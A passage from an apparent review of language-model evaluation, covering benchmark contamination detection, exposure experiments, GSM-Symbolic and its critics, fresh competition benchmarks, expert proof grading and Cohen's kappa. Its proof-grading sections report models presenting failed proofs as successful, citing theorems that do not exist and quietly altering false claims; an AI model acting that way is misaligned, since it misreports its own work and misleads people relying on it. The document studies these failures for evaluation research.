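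That is more than five times the rate from their web search, and it is probably far too high, because models can guess missing text they have never seen. If three options are 10, 20 and 40, a model can guess that the fourth is 30, and anyone who knows the subject can often supply a missing word from the rest of the sentence. One of the six models, DeepSeek-R1, never reproduced an option or a word exactly and scored only 29.2% on ordinary MMLU questions, barely above guessing. Reddy M and Karmakar interpret this as an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in reading the model's output seems a simpler explanation.

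CoDeC, the method that Zawalski and colleagues propose, tests whether extra examples help. The tester measures the model's average log-probability for the text of a question x, first on its own and then with another question from the same dataset placed in front of it. A log-probability closer to zero means more confidence. The difference is

Δ(x) = log-probability of x after the example − log-probability of x alone,

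and the score for a dataset of N questions is the share of them for which the example lowered the model's confidence:

S = (1/N) × (number of questions with Δ(x) < 0).

| Question | Alone | After an example | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.4 | −1.9 | +0.5 |
| B | −2.0 | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| C | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.3 |
| D | −2.2 | −2.1 | +0.1 |

In this invented case, the example lowered confidence for one question in four, so S is 25%. The rationale is that an example from an unfamiliar dataset gives the model information about its style and vocabulary, which makes the next question easier to predict. If the model has memorised the dataset, the example adds no information and may disrupt its recall.

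In the same comparison of seen and unseen datasets, CoDeC was correct 99.9% of the time. Some of that accuracy could come from differences in the type of text, since the seen datasets were often general training text and the unseen ones were recent benchmarks or news. But when Zawalski and colleagues trained four models on datasets, including some the models had not seen before, the CoDeC scores rose above 90% each time, which is good evidence that the method responds to exposure.

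Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. Zawalski and colleagues treat anything above 80% as a warning, but an unseen dataset can score as high as 60% if its questions vary so much that an example doesn't help. They recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. *Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) did this for GSM8K, a widely used set of school word problems. Pythia-1.4B, an old model, scored 1.3%, Qwen3-4B scored 28.2% and Falcon3-3B scored 78.1%. All are below 80%, but the differences are suspicious. CoDeC cannot distinguish between a model that saw the test questions themselves and one that saw closely similar material. It also needs the model's probabilities, which companies with closed models often withhold.

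### What exposure does to scores

Even with proof that a model saw a question, researchers would not know how much this changed its score. They can measure the effect by deliberately exposing models to benchmark questions.

Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, wrote 2,048 sets of small programming tasks. In each task, the model completes a database query or a Python program by choosing one of four values. The right value depends on a private list that appears nowhere else, so a model that has not seen the list can only guess. Singh trained two versions of each model, showing one the answers to half of the tasks and the other the answers to the other half. Each task can therefore be used to compare a version that saw the answer with one that did not, so differences in task difficulty do not affect the comparison.

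Unexposed models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. Exposure added between 3.2 and 10.7 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. The gain was nearly the same after Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and smaller after changes to the names and structure of the data (2.8 to 5.6 points). These results are clear evidence that exposure raises scores, even when the tasks are reworded. The size of the gain is a poor guide to the effect on ordinary benchmarks, where a model can work out an answer it has never seen.

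In experiments with real benchmarks, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on one half of a test, using either the exact questions or rewritten ones, with worked solutions by a stronger model. They then tested it on both halves and on a related test. The questions in MuSR are about long stories and take several steps to answer.

| Test | Training material | Half used in training | Other half | Related test |
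|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | – | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact questions | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
| MuSR | Rewritten questions | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| MBPP | None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact questions | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Rewritten questions | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

Olmo 3 improved by about 20 points on MuSR questions it had never seen, as much as on those it had trained on, but it did not improve on the related test. Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation. The evidence that it is shallow is fairly weak, because Olmo 3 was close to guessing on the related test and might have stayed there even if its reasoning had improved. Training on rewritten MBPP questions also raised its score on a different programming test by 12 points, which looks more like learning to program. Training on rewritten ZebraLogic puzzles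 hardly helped, and one way of rewriting them made the model worse.

Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a more realistic amount of exposure. They estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test question. They mixed duplicates of half of MuSR into ordinary training data at that rate and trained three small models. These scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of MuSR than models trained on clean data, though for Olmo 3 this was partly because the clean version got worse during training. Olmo's own data contained no duplicates of MuSR, so the experiment shows the effect such a rate can have, not how much any published score is inflated.

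The MuSR results undermine the simple correction in the opening example. If training on a fifth of the questions also improves a model's answers to the other four fifths, the model's score will still be too high after a tester removes that fifth.

### Gains that vanished on fresh problems

Contamination can also mislead researchers about which training methods work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, normally a correct answer. By 2025, several papers had reported that Qwen2.5 models improved on mathematics tests even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Llama models gained little or nothing from the same training.

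Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen2.5 had been trained on MATH-500, a popular set of competition problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly, compared with 3.8% and 2.4% for Llama3.1-8B. On a set of problems released after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model's figures fell to 0% and 2%.

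The team then wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, which no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen's performance on these expressions, random rewards gave no reliable gain, and reversed rewards made its performance worse.

Memorisation probably explains only part of the result. Much of the apparent gain on MATH-500 came from the model getting used to the team's chat format, since it scored much higher from the start when the questions were asked without that format. Random arithmetic problems also differ from competition mathematics in ways other than being new. But the completion test results are hard to explain unless the models had already seen the questions, and they were reason enough to distrust MATH-500 as a test of training methods for these models.

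### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

Changing a question should reveal whether a model has memorised it. The best-known test that does this is GSM-Symbolic, which Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published in 2024. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates in which names and numbers could vary. In the egg problem from earlier, 3 boxes of 12 eggs with 6 broken might become 7 boxes of 18 with 11 broken. The method would stay the same, but a memorised answer of 30 would be wrong. They generated 50 variants from each template, for a total of 5,000 questions.

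The 25 models that Mirzadeh and colleagues tested generally did worse on the variants than on the 100 originals. The researchers also added irrelevant clauses, such as a remark that five of the eggs are smaller than the others. A model that subtracts the five small eggs has misunderstood the problem. According to *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), such clauses lowered accuracy by up to 65%. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were reproducing patterns from their training data rather than reasoning logically.

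Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the first part of the study, on names and numbers, with 20 of the models. They used a statistical method that accounts for the dependence between an original question and its 50 variants, which share a template. Only eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant change. This count is not corrected for running 20 tests, of which one would be expected to come out significant by chance.

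Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase. After they allowed for this, the decline was no longer significant in four of the eight models. In five of the eight, it disappeared with every other layout of the worked examples in the prompt. They could attribute the decline purely to learned patterns in only two models.

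Nearly all the models scored lower on the variants, which gives the original study some support because so consistent a pattern is unlikely to be chance, even if few of the individual declines are significant. This support is weaker than it seems, because all the models answered the same 100 original questions. If those happened to be slightly easier than their variants, for example because the numbers were smaller, every model's score would fall.

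The re-analysis is also limited because it left out the irrelevant clauses, which had caused the largest drops, and OpenAI's models, which were among the strongest in the original study. All 20 models it covered had fewer than 30 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) and are now old, and neither study provides much evidence about current models.

Newer results suggest that changes of wording no longer affect strong models much. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied seven kinds of alteration, at increasing strength, to the same 100 problems. The stronger models largely handled changes to format and wording. They did badly where the right response was to decline to answer, and worst on questions with an impossible premise, such as a shop with 36 eggs in which 40 break. Gemini 4 Carbon's near-perfect score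 on the varied mathematical and symbolic questions of Humanity's First Exam also suggests that strong models can handle changes of wording.

### What a drop in the score shows

A lower score on altered questions may have causes other than memorisation. The new numbers may be harder to calculate with, or the alteration may have made the question ambiguous. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* notes that all three solution methods it compared failed on some of the same GSM-Symbolic problems, and suggests giving these problems to people to find out whether the problems are at fault. Irrelevant clauses raise a similar doubt. School problems rarely mention an unneeded quantity, so a reader may reasonably try to use it. A model that subtracts the small eggs has still made a mistake, but it may have misunderstood the question rather than been unable to reason about it.

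Good controls can rule out some of these causes. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) pairs each irrelevant clause with a harmless filler clause of the same length, to separate the effect of distraction from the effect of added length. Adding similar filler to ordinary GSM-Symbolic problems changed accuracy by at most 1.6 points, so length alone seems to matter little.

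Using a language model to rewrite questions can introduce bias. Reddy M and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase about 100 MMLU questions. The average score of the six models they tested fell by 5.1 points, but GPT-4o's own score rose by 8.9 points. With so few questions, either change could be partly due to chance, but questions written in a model's own style may also be easier for it to follow.

Larger alterations are better at ruling out memorised answers, but they also tend to change the task more. Senatorov and colleagues kept the GSM8K problems but redefined the arithmetic operators, so that "3 × 12" might mean twice the first number plus five times the second, or 66. Memorised answers no longer work, but the model has to apply an unfamiliar rule at every step, and a low score could be due only to difficulty in doing so.

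A model that does equally well on altered questions did not simply memorise the answers, but it may still have had a lot of practice on similar questions. In LeakScale, exposure to questions still helped after they were reworded, and on MuSR, training on some questions helped just as much with others. If reasoning means searching for a solution, practice may have made the search unnecessary, and changing the names and numbers will not reveal this. Altered questions are therefore better for detecting memorised answers than for showing that a model reasons.

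### Fresh, private and regenerated questions

The most convincing remedy is to use questions that did not exist when the company trained the model. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) do this in *MathArena* by running models on mathematics competition problems within hours or days of the problems' release. By late 2025 they had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems.

They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, the American contest. To allow for differences in difficulty, they assumed that a given percentile among human contestants represented the same ability in both years. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this comparison predicted, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent competition whose problems are less likely to be in training data. Models may not find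 the same problems hard as people do, but that would not easily explain why the gap was so much larger on AIME.

Even new problems may resemble older ones. Balunovic and colleagues found similar versions of eight of the 30 AIME 2025 problems already online, though mostly of the easier ones. Few suitable competitions take place each year, and each set of problems is new only once. The best models averaged about 91% on the four main contests of 2025, and Balunovic and colleagues expected such contests to stop distinguishing between top models as early as 2026.

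The small number of problems also makes the scores less certain than they look. Balunovic and colleagues report a score of 91.3% for GPT-5, with a margin of 2.4 points. They calculate this margin as if four attempts at each of 130 problems were 520 independent answers. If a model's four attempts at a problem usually all succeed or all fail, the margin for its score on problems of this kind in general could be about twice as wide.

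A designer can instead keep the questions or answers private. First Proof, a set of mathematical research problems, released its questions with the solutions encrypted. Private tests take longer to become contaminated, but they are expensive, and outsiders cannot check the results or look for errors in the answer key. Balunovic and colleagues point out that Humanity's Last Exam needed a prize pool of $500,000 to attract questions, and that the owners of a private test may give some companies access and refuse others. Testing a closed model also makes the questions less secret, because the tester has to send them to the company that operates the model.

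Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, propose publishing benchmarks in a form that models can answer but not learn from. When a language model reads a question, it computes intermediate values and uses them to write its answer. Benchmark designers would publish these values instead of the text, which ordinary training requires. Different models compute different values, so the published values would have to be translated for each model, and translation errors could look like reasoning errors. The questions also might not stay hidden, because a model that can answer a question from these values might be able to repeat it.

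Regenerating questions from templates takes much less work and gives an unlimited supply. It protects against verbatim copying but does little against soft contamination, because all the variants are solved the same way. Another approach is to keep collecting questions that current models get wrong. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* describes a proof that progress on such benchmarks can stall after a few rounds. Any benchmark that keeps changing also makes it hard to compare this year's models with last year's.

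When a model can search the web during a test, Wang and colleagues recommend blocking the sites that hold the benchmark and publishing the model's search history, so that others can check whether it found the answers online.

### Can rankings survive contamination?

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning." His book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), sets out the case against them, including people's incentive to game any measure they compete on. But Hardt has also studied why benchmarks drove progress anyway, and much of the explanation is that rankings are more robust than scores.

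The main evidence comes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures that researchers used for years to compare image-recognition programs. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports that programs that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other collections, though their accuracy differed from one collection to the next. Researchers then built ImageNot, which matches ImageNet in size but is otherwise as different as they could make it. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet era from scratch on ImageNot, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

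That experiment gave every design the same training data, but companies choose their own data for language models. This difference can change a ranking, as the opening example shows. Suppose model A's true accuracy is 60% and model B's is 64%. If both have seen the same fifth of the questions and answer 95% of those correctly, they score 67% and 70.2%, and B is still ahead. If only A has seen them, it scores 67% against B's 64% and wrongly ranks first.

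Rankings stay informative if contamination helps all the models about equally, or if the models differ much more in ability than in exposure. The order of the models on MathArena was similar across three of the 2025 competitions, which is some evidence that rankings are stable on fresh problems. But the 2024 AIME problems inflated QwQ-Preview-32B's score far more than its rivals' scores, which shows that contamination can help models unequally.

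Testers can bring the conditions closer to those of ImageNot by training every model on the same practice material before the test, so that none has an advantage from coaching. This works best when the models differ mainly in how much practice they have had, but outsiders often cannot train closed models. The method also corrects only the comparison between models. Finding out whether a model gets 60% or 67% of new problems right still requires problems that it has not seen.

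## How experts grade written reasoning

Testing models on new problems prevents them from relying on memorised answers, but checking the final answer against a key doesn't distinguish a proof from a lucky guess. Someone has to read the argument to do that. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026) notes that many researchers still rely on human experts to grade difficult proofs, although this limits how many proofs they can evaluate.

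The experts usually read the solution that a model presents at the end, not the reasoning trace before it, which some companies hide. A high grade therefore shows that the model can write a sound argument, but gives little evidence of how the model found it.

### Correct or incorrect

The simplest way to grade a proof is to label it "correct" or "incorrect". Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *The Open Proof Corpus*, collected such labels for 5,062 proofs that six models wrote for 1,010 competition problems. The 13 judges had all taken part in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for it. A judge saw the problem, an official solution if there was one, and the proof without the model's name, then chose a label and wrote a short justification.

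Written guidelines set out which omissions a correct proof could contain. Judges could abstain if a proof was too convoluted or outside their expertise. They could also flag a verdict as uncertain, and did so for fewer than 3% of the proofs. About a tenth of the proofs went to a second judge, and a coordinator reviewed the disagreements. Most arose because one judge had overlooked an error, so clearer guidelines would not have helped.

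The grading took four weeks, or about 14 proofs per judge per day. To speed it up, the team gave judges a list of possible faults in each proof. The model o4-mini wrote these lists, with instructions not to give a verdict. Judges' agreement with o4-mini's own verdicts did not change significantly once they had the lists, which is some reassurance that the lists did not sway their verdicts. The lists could still have drawn attention to the kinds of fault that a model detects and away from others.

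### Marks out of seven

When graders can only mark a proof right or wrong, one with a small gap gets the same mark as a wild guess. Olympiads avoid this by marking each solution from 0 to 7, and Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, did the same for models' solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The olympiad doesn't publish a marking scheme, so the team checked solutions from an online forum and used them to write a scheme for each problem. Four graders with olympiad experience practised on three problems from the previous year. Two of them then marked each solution independently and recorded their reasons for any partial credit. They used their judgement when a solution took an approach that the scheme didn't cover.

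This example applies an invented scheme of this kind to two attempts at the functional equation from the first section, f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). In the first, the solver guesses f(x) = kx and checks it. In the second, the solver also proves that f is additive, but then wrongly concludes that every additive function has the form kx.

| Step | Marks available | Guess and check | Stops at additivity |
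|---|---|---|---|
| States f(x) = kx and checks that it works | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Shows that f(0) = 0 and f(−y) = −f(y) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Shows that f is additive | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Returns to the original equation to show f(t) = t f(1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 1 | 4 |

A judge choosing only between correct and incorrect would call both attempts incorrect. The marking scheme gives them different marks, but its writer could reasonably have chosen differently. Some olympiad markers would give nothing for the guess. If all six answers on a paper could be guessed, one mark for each would let a model collect 6 of the 42 marks without proving anything, which is three times what most of the models scored on the 2025 olympiad.

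The scheme also sets the score for some borderline cases in advance. A solution that correctly derives f(x) = kx but omits the check that it satisfies the equation would get 6. With only two labels, the grade would depend on whether the guidelines allow that check to be left out as obvious.

### Labels on individual steps

Graders can also record where an argument fails. In Petrov and colleagues' study, graders noted the first wrong or inadequately explained step in each failed solution and classified it as faulty logic, an unproven or false assumption, a strategy that could not work, or a miscalculation. In the second attempt in the table, a grader would label the sentence that jumps from additivity to f(x) = kx.

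Graders who stop at the first error save time and need no rule for later steps that follow correctly from a mistake. Labelling every step is the most laborious of these procedures. The judges for the Open Proof Corpus could comment on individual sentences but did not have to label every one.

### Right answers without proofs in 2025

Early in 2025, experts who read models' solutions found them far worse than the final answers suggested. In *Brains vs. Bytes*, Mahdavi and colleagues used 455 problems shortlisted for the IMO between 2009 and 2023. The seven evaluators were former national-level olympiad medallists or had, or were studying for, a relevant doctorate. They labelled each solution correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the team leader reviewed their labels and discussed borderline cases separately. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, produced correct solutions only 3.8% of the time.

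Some of the problems asked for a definite answer, which allowed a direct comparison between answers and solutions.

| Model | Right final answers | Share of those with a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63.2% | 0% |
| o3-mini | 48.3% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 43.8% | 0% |
| o1-mini | 35.0% | 0% |
| o1 | 30.8% | 12.5% |

The last column is probably based on very few solutions, since 12.5% is one in eight and 14.3% is one in seven. Its exact figures are therefore unreliable, but the gap is too large and consistent to be due to chance.

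The evaluators sorted the faults into six fallacies:

- Proof by example: the model checks a few cases and concludes that the claim always holds.
- Proposal without verification: it offers a method or claim with no supporting argument, often after a phrase such as "It is easy to show that".
- Inventing wrong facts: it relies on a theorem or definition that does not exist.
- Begging the question: it assumes what it is supposed to prove.
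- Solution by trial-and-error: it finds something that works and ignores the alternatives, as in the guess at the functional equation.
- Calculation mistakes: it makes an error in arithmetic or algebra that is serious enough to undermine the conclusion.

Invented facts were the most common fault in four of the five models. Proof by example and trial-and-error were more common when the problem asked for a final answer, where guessing can succeed. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the invented facts come from training that rewards correct final answers regardless of the argument. This explanation is plausible, but their study did not test it.

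*Proof or Bluff?* reached a similar conclusion with problems that most of its models could not have seen. Petrov and colleagues gave 11 models four attempts at each problem. Out of 42 marks, a May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 12.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro 10.3, o3 9.1 and o4-mini 8.0. None of the other seven averaged more than 2.0. The study added the four leading models after the initial grading, so the graders knew more about which model's work they were reading, and three of the four were released after the problems were public. Both could have raised the leaders' scores, so the low scores of the other seven are more reliable than the size of the gap.

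The models also presented nearly all their attempts as successful, even when they had failed, whereas human contestants usually know whether they have solved a problem. Habits learned from tests graded by answer key caused further errors. One model, QwQ, correctly found that all even numbers satisfied a problem's conditions but gave 2 as its final answer, because it had learned to end with a single boxed answer.

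In the Open Proof Corpus, from later in 2025, o4-mini solved almost 20% of the IMO shortlist problems it attempted, five times the best rate in *Brains vs. Bytes*. Across the whole corpus, 43% of the proofs were correct, though the team had looked for problems that models would solve about half the time.

The gap between final-answer accuracy and proof accuracy had also come to vary widely between models. Dekoninck and colleagues took problems with definite answers and had judges read the proofs in solutions that reached the right answer. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy fell by only 8%, while o3's fell by almost 30%. The two models had similar final-answer accuracy, so grading answers alone would not have shown this difference.

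### The 2026 olympiads

In July 2025 an experimental OpenAI model reached the gold-medal standard on that year's IMO problems. OpenAI's Alexander Wei said it had worked "under the same rules as human contestants", in an announcement included in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. The models then available to the public did less well. Epoch AI's *We Didn't Learn Much from the IMO* reports that the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved one problem and earned substantial partial credit on two others, counting the best of its four attempts at each problem.

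A year later, a public model solved all six problems of the 2026 IMO. Anthropic describes the test in the system card for Claude Opus 5, the document on the model's abilities and risks that accompanied its release. The model wrote four solutions to each problem without tools, and a panel of three language models accepted all 24. Human experts then marked one solution to each problem and gave every one 7 out of 7. The total of 42 was above the gold-medal threshold of 29.

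Anthropic decided in advance which six solutions the experts would read, so it could not pick the best ones. The result for the other 18 depends on a panel of three, two of which were Anthropic's own models. Still, six perfect marks from human graders are far above the scores of early 2025.

The US olympiad has lost its value as a test in the same way. MathArena, which Balunovic and colleagues began as a collection of fresh competition problems, evaluated models on the 2026 olympiad. It also had the official juries of the 2025 Putnam and Miklós Schweitzer university competitions grade models' work. Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond Benchmarks* that MathArena has now retired all its competition benchmarks because of saturation and concerns about contamination.

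It is harder to say how much of the gap between answers and proofs remains in current models, because the studies that measured it directly, by having experts read the proofs behind right answers, all used models from 2025 or earlier. The 2026 olympiad results leave little room for a gap at that level in the strongest models. For research mathematics, MathArena's BrokenArXiv test offers some indirect evidence. It asks a model to prove a claim that a recent paper has shown to be false. A response gets 0 points for claiming a proof, 1 for quietly changing the claim, 2 for admitting failure, and 3 for identifying the claim as false. A language model marks the responses, but this is easier than usual because any claimed proof of a false statement must be wrong.

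In August 2026, none of GPT-6 Astra's 168 responses claimed a proof. The model identified the statement as false in 77 and said it could not prove it in the other 91. By contrast, in 2025, models in the Open Proof Corpus admitted failure in only 114 of more than 1,700 incorrect solutions.

Other models have not improved as much. Between August and October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 83–88% on MathArena's research questions with definite answers, but 40–54% on the false claims. A model that always declined to give a proof would have scored 67%. No open-weight model beat that figure either. A model that scores well on final answers may therefore still fail to recognise when it has no proof.

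### First Proof's second batch

Olympiad problems have short solutions that the organisers already know, but research problems may not. First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests models on problems that arose in its contributors' own research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second batch, in June 2026, and its grading process, which was modelled on peer review at mathematics journals. Nature called this batch the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the training data and formal grading by mathematicians.

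Contributors supplied problems they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages that another expert checked. The contributors also tried their problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and these models solved none of the ten problems that the organisers selected. Because this screening favoured difficult problems, the final scores do not estimate how often models can solve research problems in general.

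The organisers ran four systems themselves, with no human help during the run and a limit of 24 hours. One was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. University teams wrote the other three, which are programs that call public models many times, for example to check and revise a draft. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the Moonshot Harness, from UCLA, relied mainly on the same OpenAI model. Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

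Thirty mathematicians, three for each problem, refereed the solutions, mostly at a two-day meeting at Harvard. Two or three of them read each solution, which was labelled with an animal's name so that only the editors knew which system had written it. The referees gave most weight to correctness and chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions or reject. The editors then combined their recommendations into a single decision.

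The first two verdicts counted as a pass, so the line between minor and major revisions mattered most. When referees were unsure about a solution with an error or gap, the organisers told them to imagine a mathematician in the field making the repair. If the referees were confident enough in the repair not to need to check it, the revisions were minor. A correct and comprehensible solution could not be graded below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

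| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Reject | Passed | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil produced nothing for one problem because of errors in OpenAI's service. The organisers think it would plausibly have passed, since ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's solution to that problem was essentially flawless, so Scientific American gives ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven out of 10". Momus also had technical problems, which its developers say corrupted some runs, so its score may understate its ability.

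The organisers conclude that programs of this kind can improve on the model they run on, at substantial cost, but the evidence for improvement is thin. The Moonshot Harness passed the same five problems as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone and cost 41 times as much. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro failed, but this could easily be luck, since there were only ten problems and one run each.

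Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. The best was ProofCouncil's answer to a question about random processes, which all three referees rated essentially flawless. It proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution did. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported proof of that problem cited a theorem equivalent to the one it had to prove, but the cited paper contains no such theorem.

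Referees repeatedly found that solutions covered routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones. This is the fallacy of proposal without verification at a much higher level, and it can be difficult to catch. On the random-process problem, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a complete proof and reached the right conclusion, so it would have received full marks if graded against an answer key. But the proof cited a result as holding everywhere when it holds only almost everywhere, an error that the organisers say a non-expert would have found hard to isolate.

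A solution could pass without being fit to publish. All three passing solutions to a problem about Möbius bands closely followed a published paper by the problem's author, Richard Schwartz, without properly acknowledging it, and two even reused his labels. The organisers say a human author would have faced a charge of plagiarism, but the mathematics was correct, so the verdict was minor revisions.

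A pass did not always mean a complete answer, either. One problem asked for which values of a probability p a certain inequality always holds, and even the contributors had proved it only for p below 10⁻⁴⁶. ProofCouncil missed that result but proved the inequality for other values, some of them apparently new, and the referees passed it. This seems sensible for research, where partial results have value, but it means the number of passes is not exactly the number of problems solved.

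Grading of this quality is hard to scale. First Proof used 30 specialists to grade 39 solutions, while the Open Proof Corpus used 13 judges for more than 5,000. The tested systems also run on models that are no longer the newest, so the scores show what was possible in the spring of 2026.

### Moral dilemmas and visual puzzles

Many questions outside mathematics have no single right answer and no accepted form of proof, but experts can still write a checklist of what good reasoning about a question should include or avoid. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, has checklists for 1,000 moral dilemmas, with more than 23,000 criteria in total. The criteria include identifying the relevant moral considerations, weighing them against each other and giving advice that somebody could act on, so two responses can reach opposite conclusions and both score well.

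Experts mainly write the checklist. A language model can then compare any number of responses with it, so testing another model takes little extra work. In borderline cases, the marker still has to decide whether a response really weighs a consideration or only mentions it. Checklists can also favour long responses that mention everything, unless the scoring adjusts for length. MoReBench found that models' results on maths, coding and science tests did not predict their results on its moral dilemmas. If its checklists are sound, a high score in those subjects is poor evidence of good moral reasoning.

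In a 2025 study, researchers including Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute graded models' explanations on ConceptARC, a set of puzzles that each have a right answer. The solver sees a few examples of a coloured grid before and after a change, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The researchers asked models to state the rule as well as produce the grid, then judged whether the stated rule was the one the puzzle's designer intended.

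Suppose that in every example the largest shape survives and is red. "Keep the largest shape" and "keep the red shape" both fit the examples, and both give the right answer if the largest shape in the new grid is also red. When the researchers presented the grids as text, some models matched people's accuracy but stated the intended rule much less often than people did. With images, the models' accuracy fell sharply, although the models often stated the intended rule and then failed to apply it. Accuracy alone therefore overstated the models' ability at abstraction with text and understated it with images.

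## Disagreement and bias among human judges

An expert's grade is of little use if another competent expert would have given a different one. The simplest check is percentage agreement, which is how often two people grading the same proofs reach the same verdict. This figure can be high even if neither grader reads the proofs. Two graders who pass everything will always agree, and if nearly all the proofs are correct, they will also almost always be right.

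### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa allows for agreement by luck. It compares the observed agreement, pₒ, with the agreement pₑ that the graders would reach if each gave out the same number of passes and fails at random:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Complete agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Suppose two graders mark 100 proofs of mixed quality.

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails |
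|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 45 | 5 |
| Grader 1 fails | 5 | 45 |

The two judges agree on 90 of the 100 proofs. Each judge passes 50, so by chance both would pass a proof 25% of the time and both would fail it another 25%. The agreement expected by chance, pₑ, is therefore 0.50, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

Now suppose they mark 100 proofs by a stronger model.

| | Grader 2 passes | Grader 2 fails |
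|---|---|---|
| Grader 1 passes | 85 | 5 |
| Grader 1 fails | 5 | 5 |

They agree on 90 again, but each now passes 90% of the proofs. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82, and kappa falls to (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

A prevalence-adjusted version of kappa removes the effect of the high proportion of passes by fixing chance agreement at 50%. With two labels it equals 2pₒ − 1, which is 0.80 for both tables. This makes the two sets comparable, but the adjusted kappa is only percentage agreement on a different scale.

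The lower kappa reflects a real problem. When one grader fails a proof, the other also fails it 90% of the time in the first table but only half the time in the second. This difference matters to anyone who relies on graders to catch the occasional bad proof, and neither the 90% agreement rate nor the adjusted 0.80 shows it.

But kappa can also fall when graders are just as accurate as before, because it depends on the share of proofs that are correct. Two graders who each give the right verdict 95% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, would have a kappa of about 0.81 if half the proofs are correct, 0.61 if 90% are correct and 0.25 if 98% are. As models improve, studies will tend to report lower kappas for grading of the same quality.

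A published kappa or percentage is therefore hard to interpret unless the study also reports how many proofs each grader passed. Small samples also make kappa imprecise, and in the second table its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.8. For marks from 0 to 7, weighted kappa is more suitable because it gives partial credit for near misses, while ordinary kappa counts a 6 and a 7 as complete disagreement. No version of kappa can detect an error that both graders missed.

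### Why graders disagree

Graders sometimes disagree because one of them has made a mistake. Most disagreements in the Open Proof Corpus arose this way, and pointing out the overlooked error should settle them.

A vague standard can also cause disagreement. If the guidelines ask for a complete proof without saying what it may leave out, two graders can notice the same gap and treat it differently. First Proof's rule for separating minor from major revisions was meant to prevent this.

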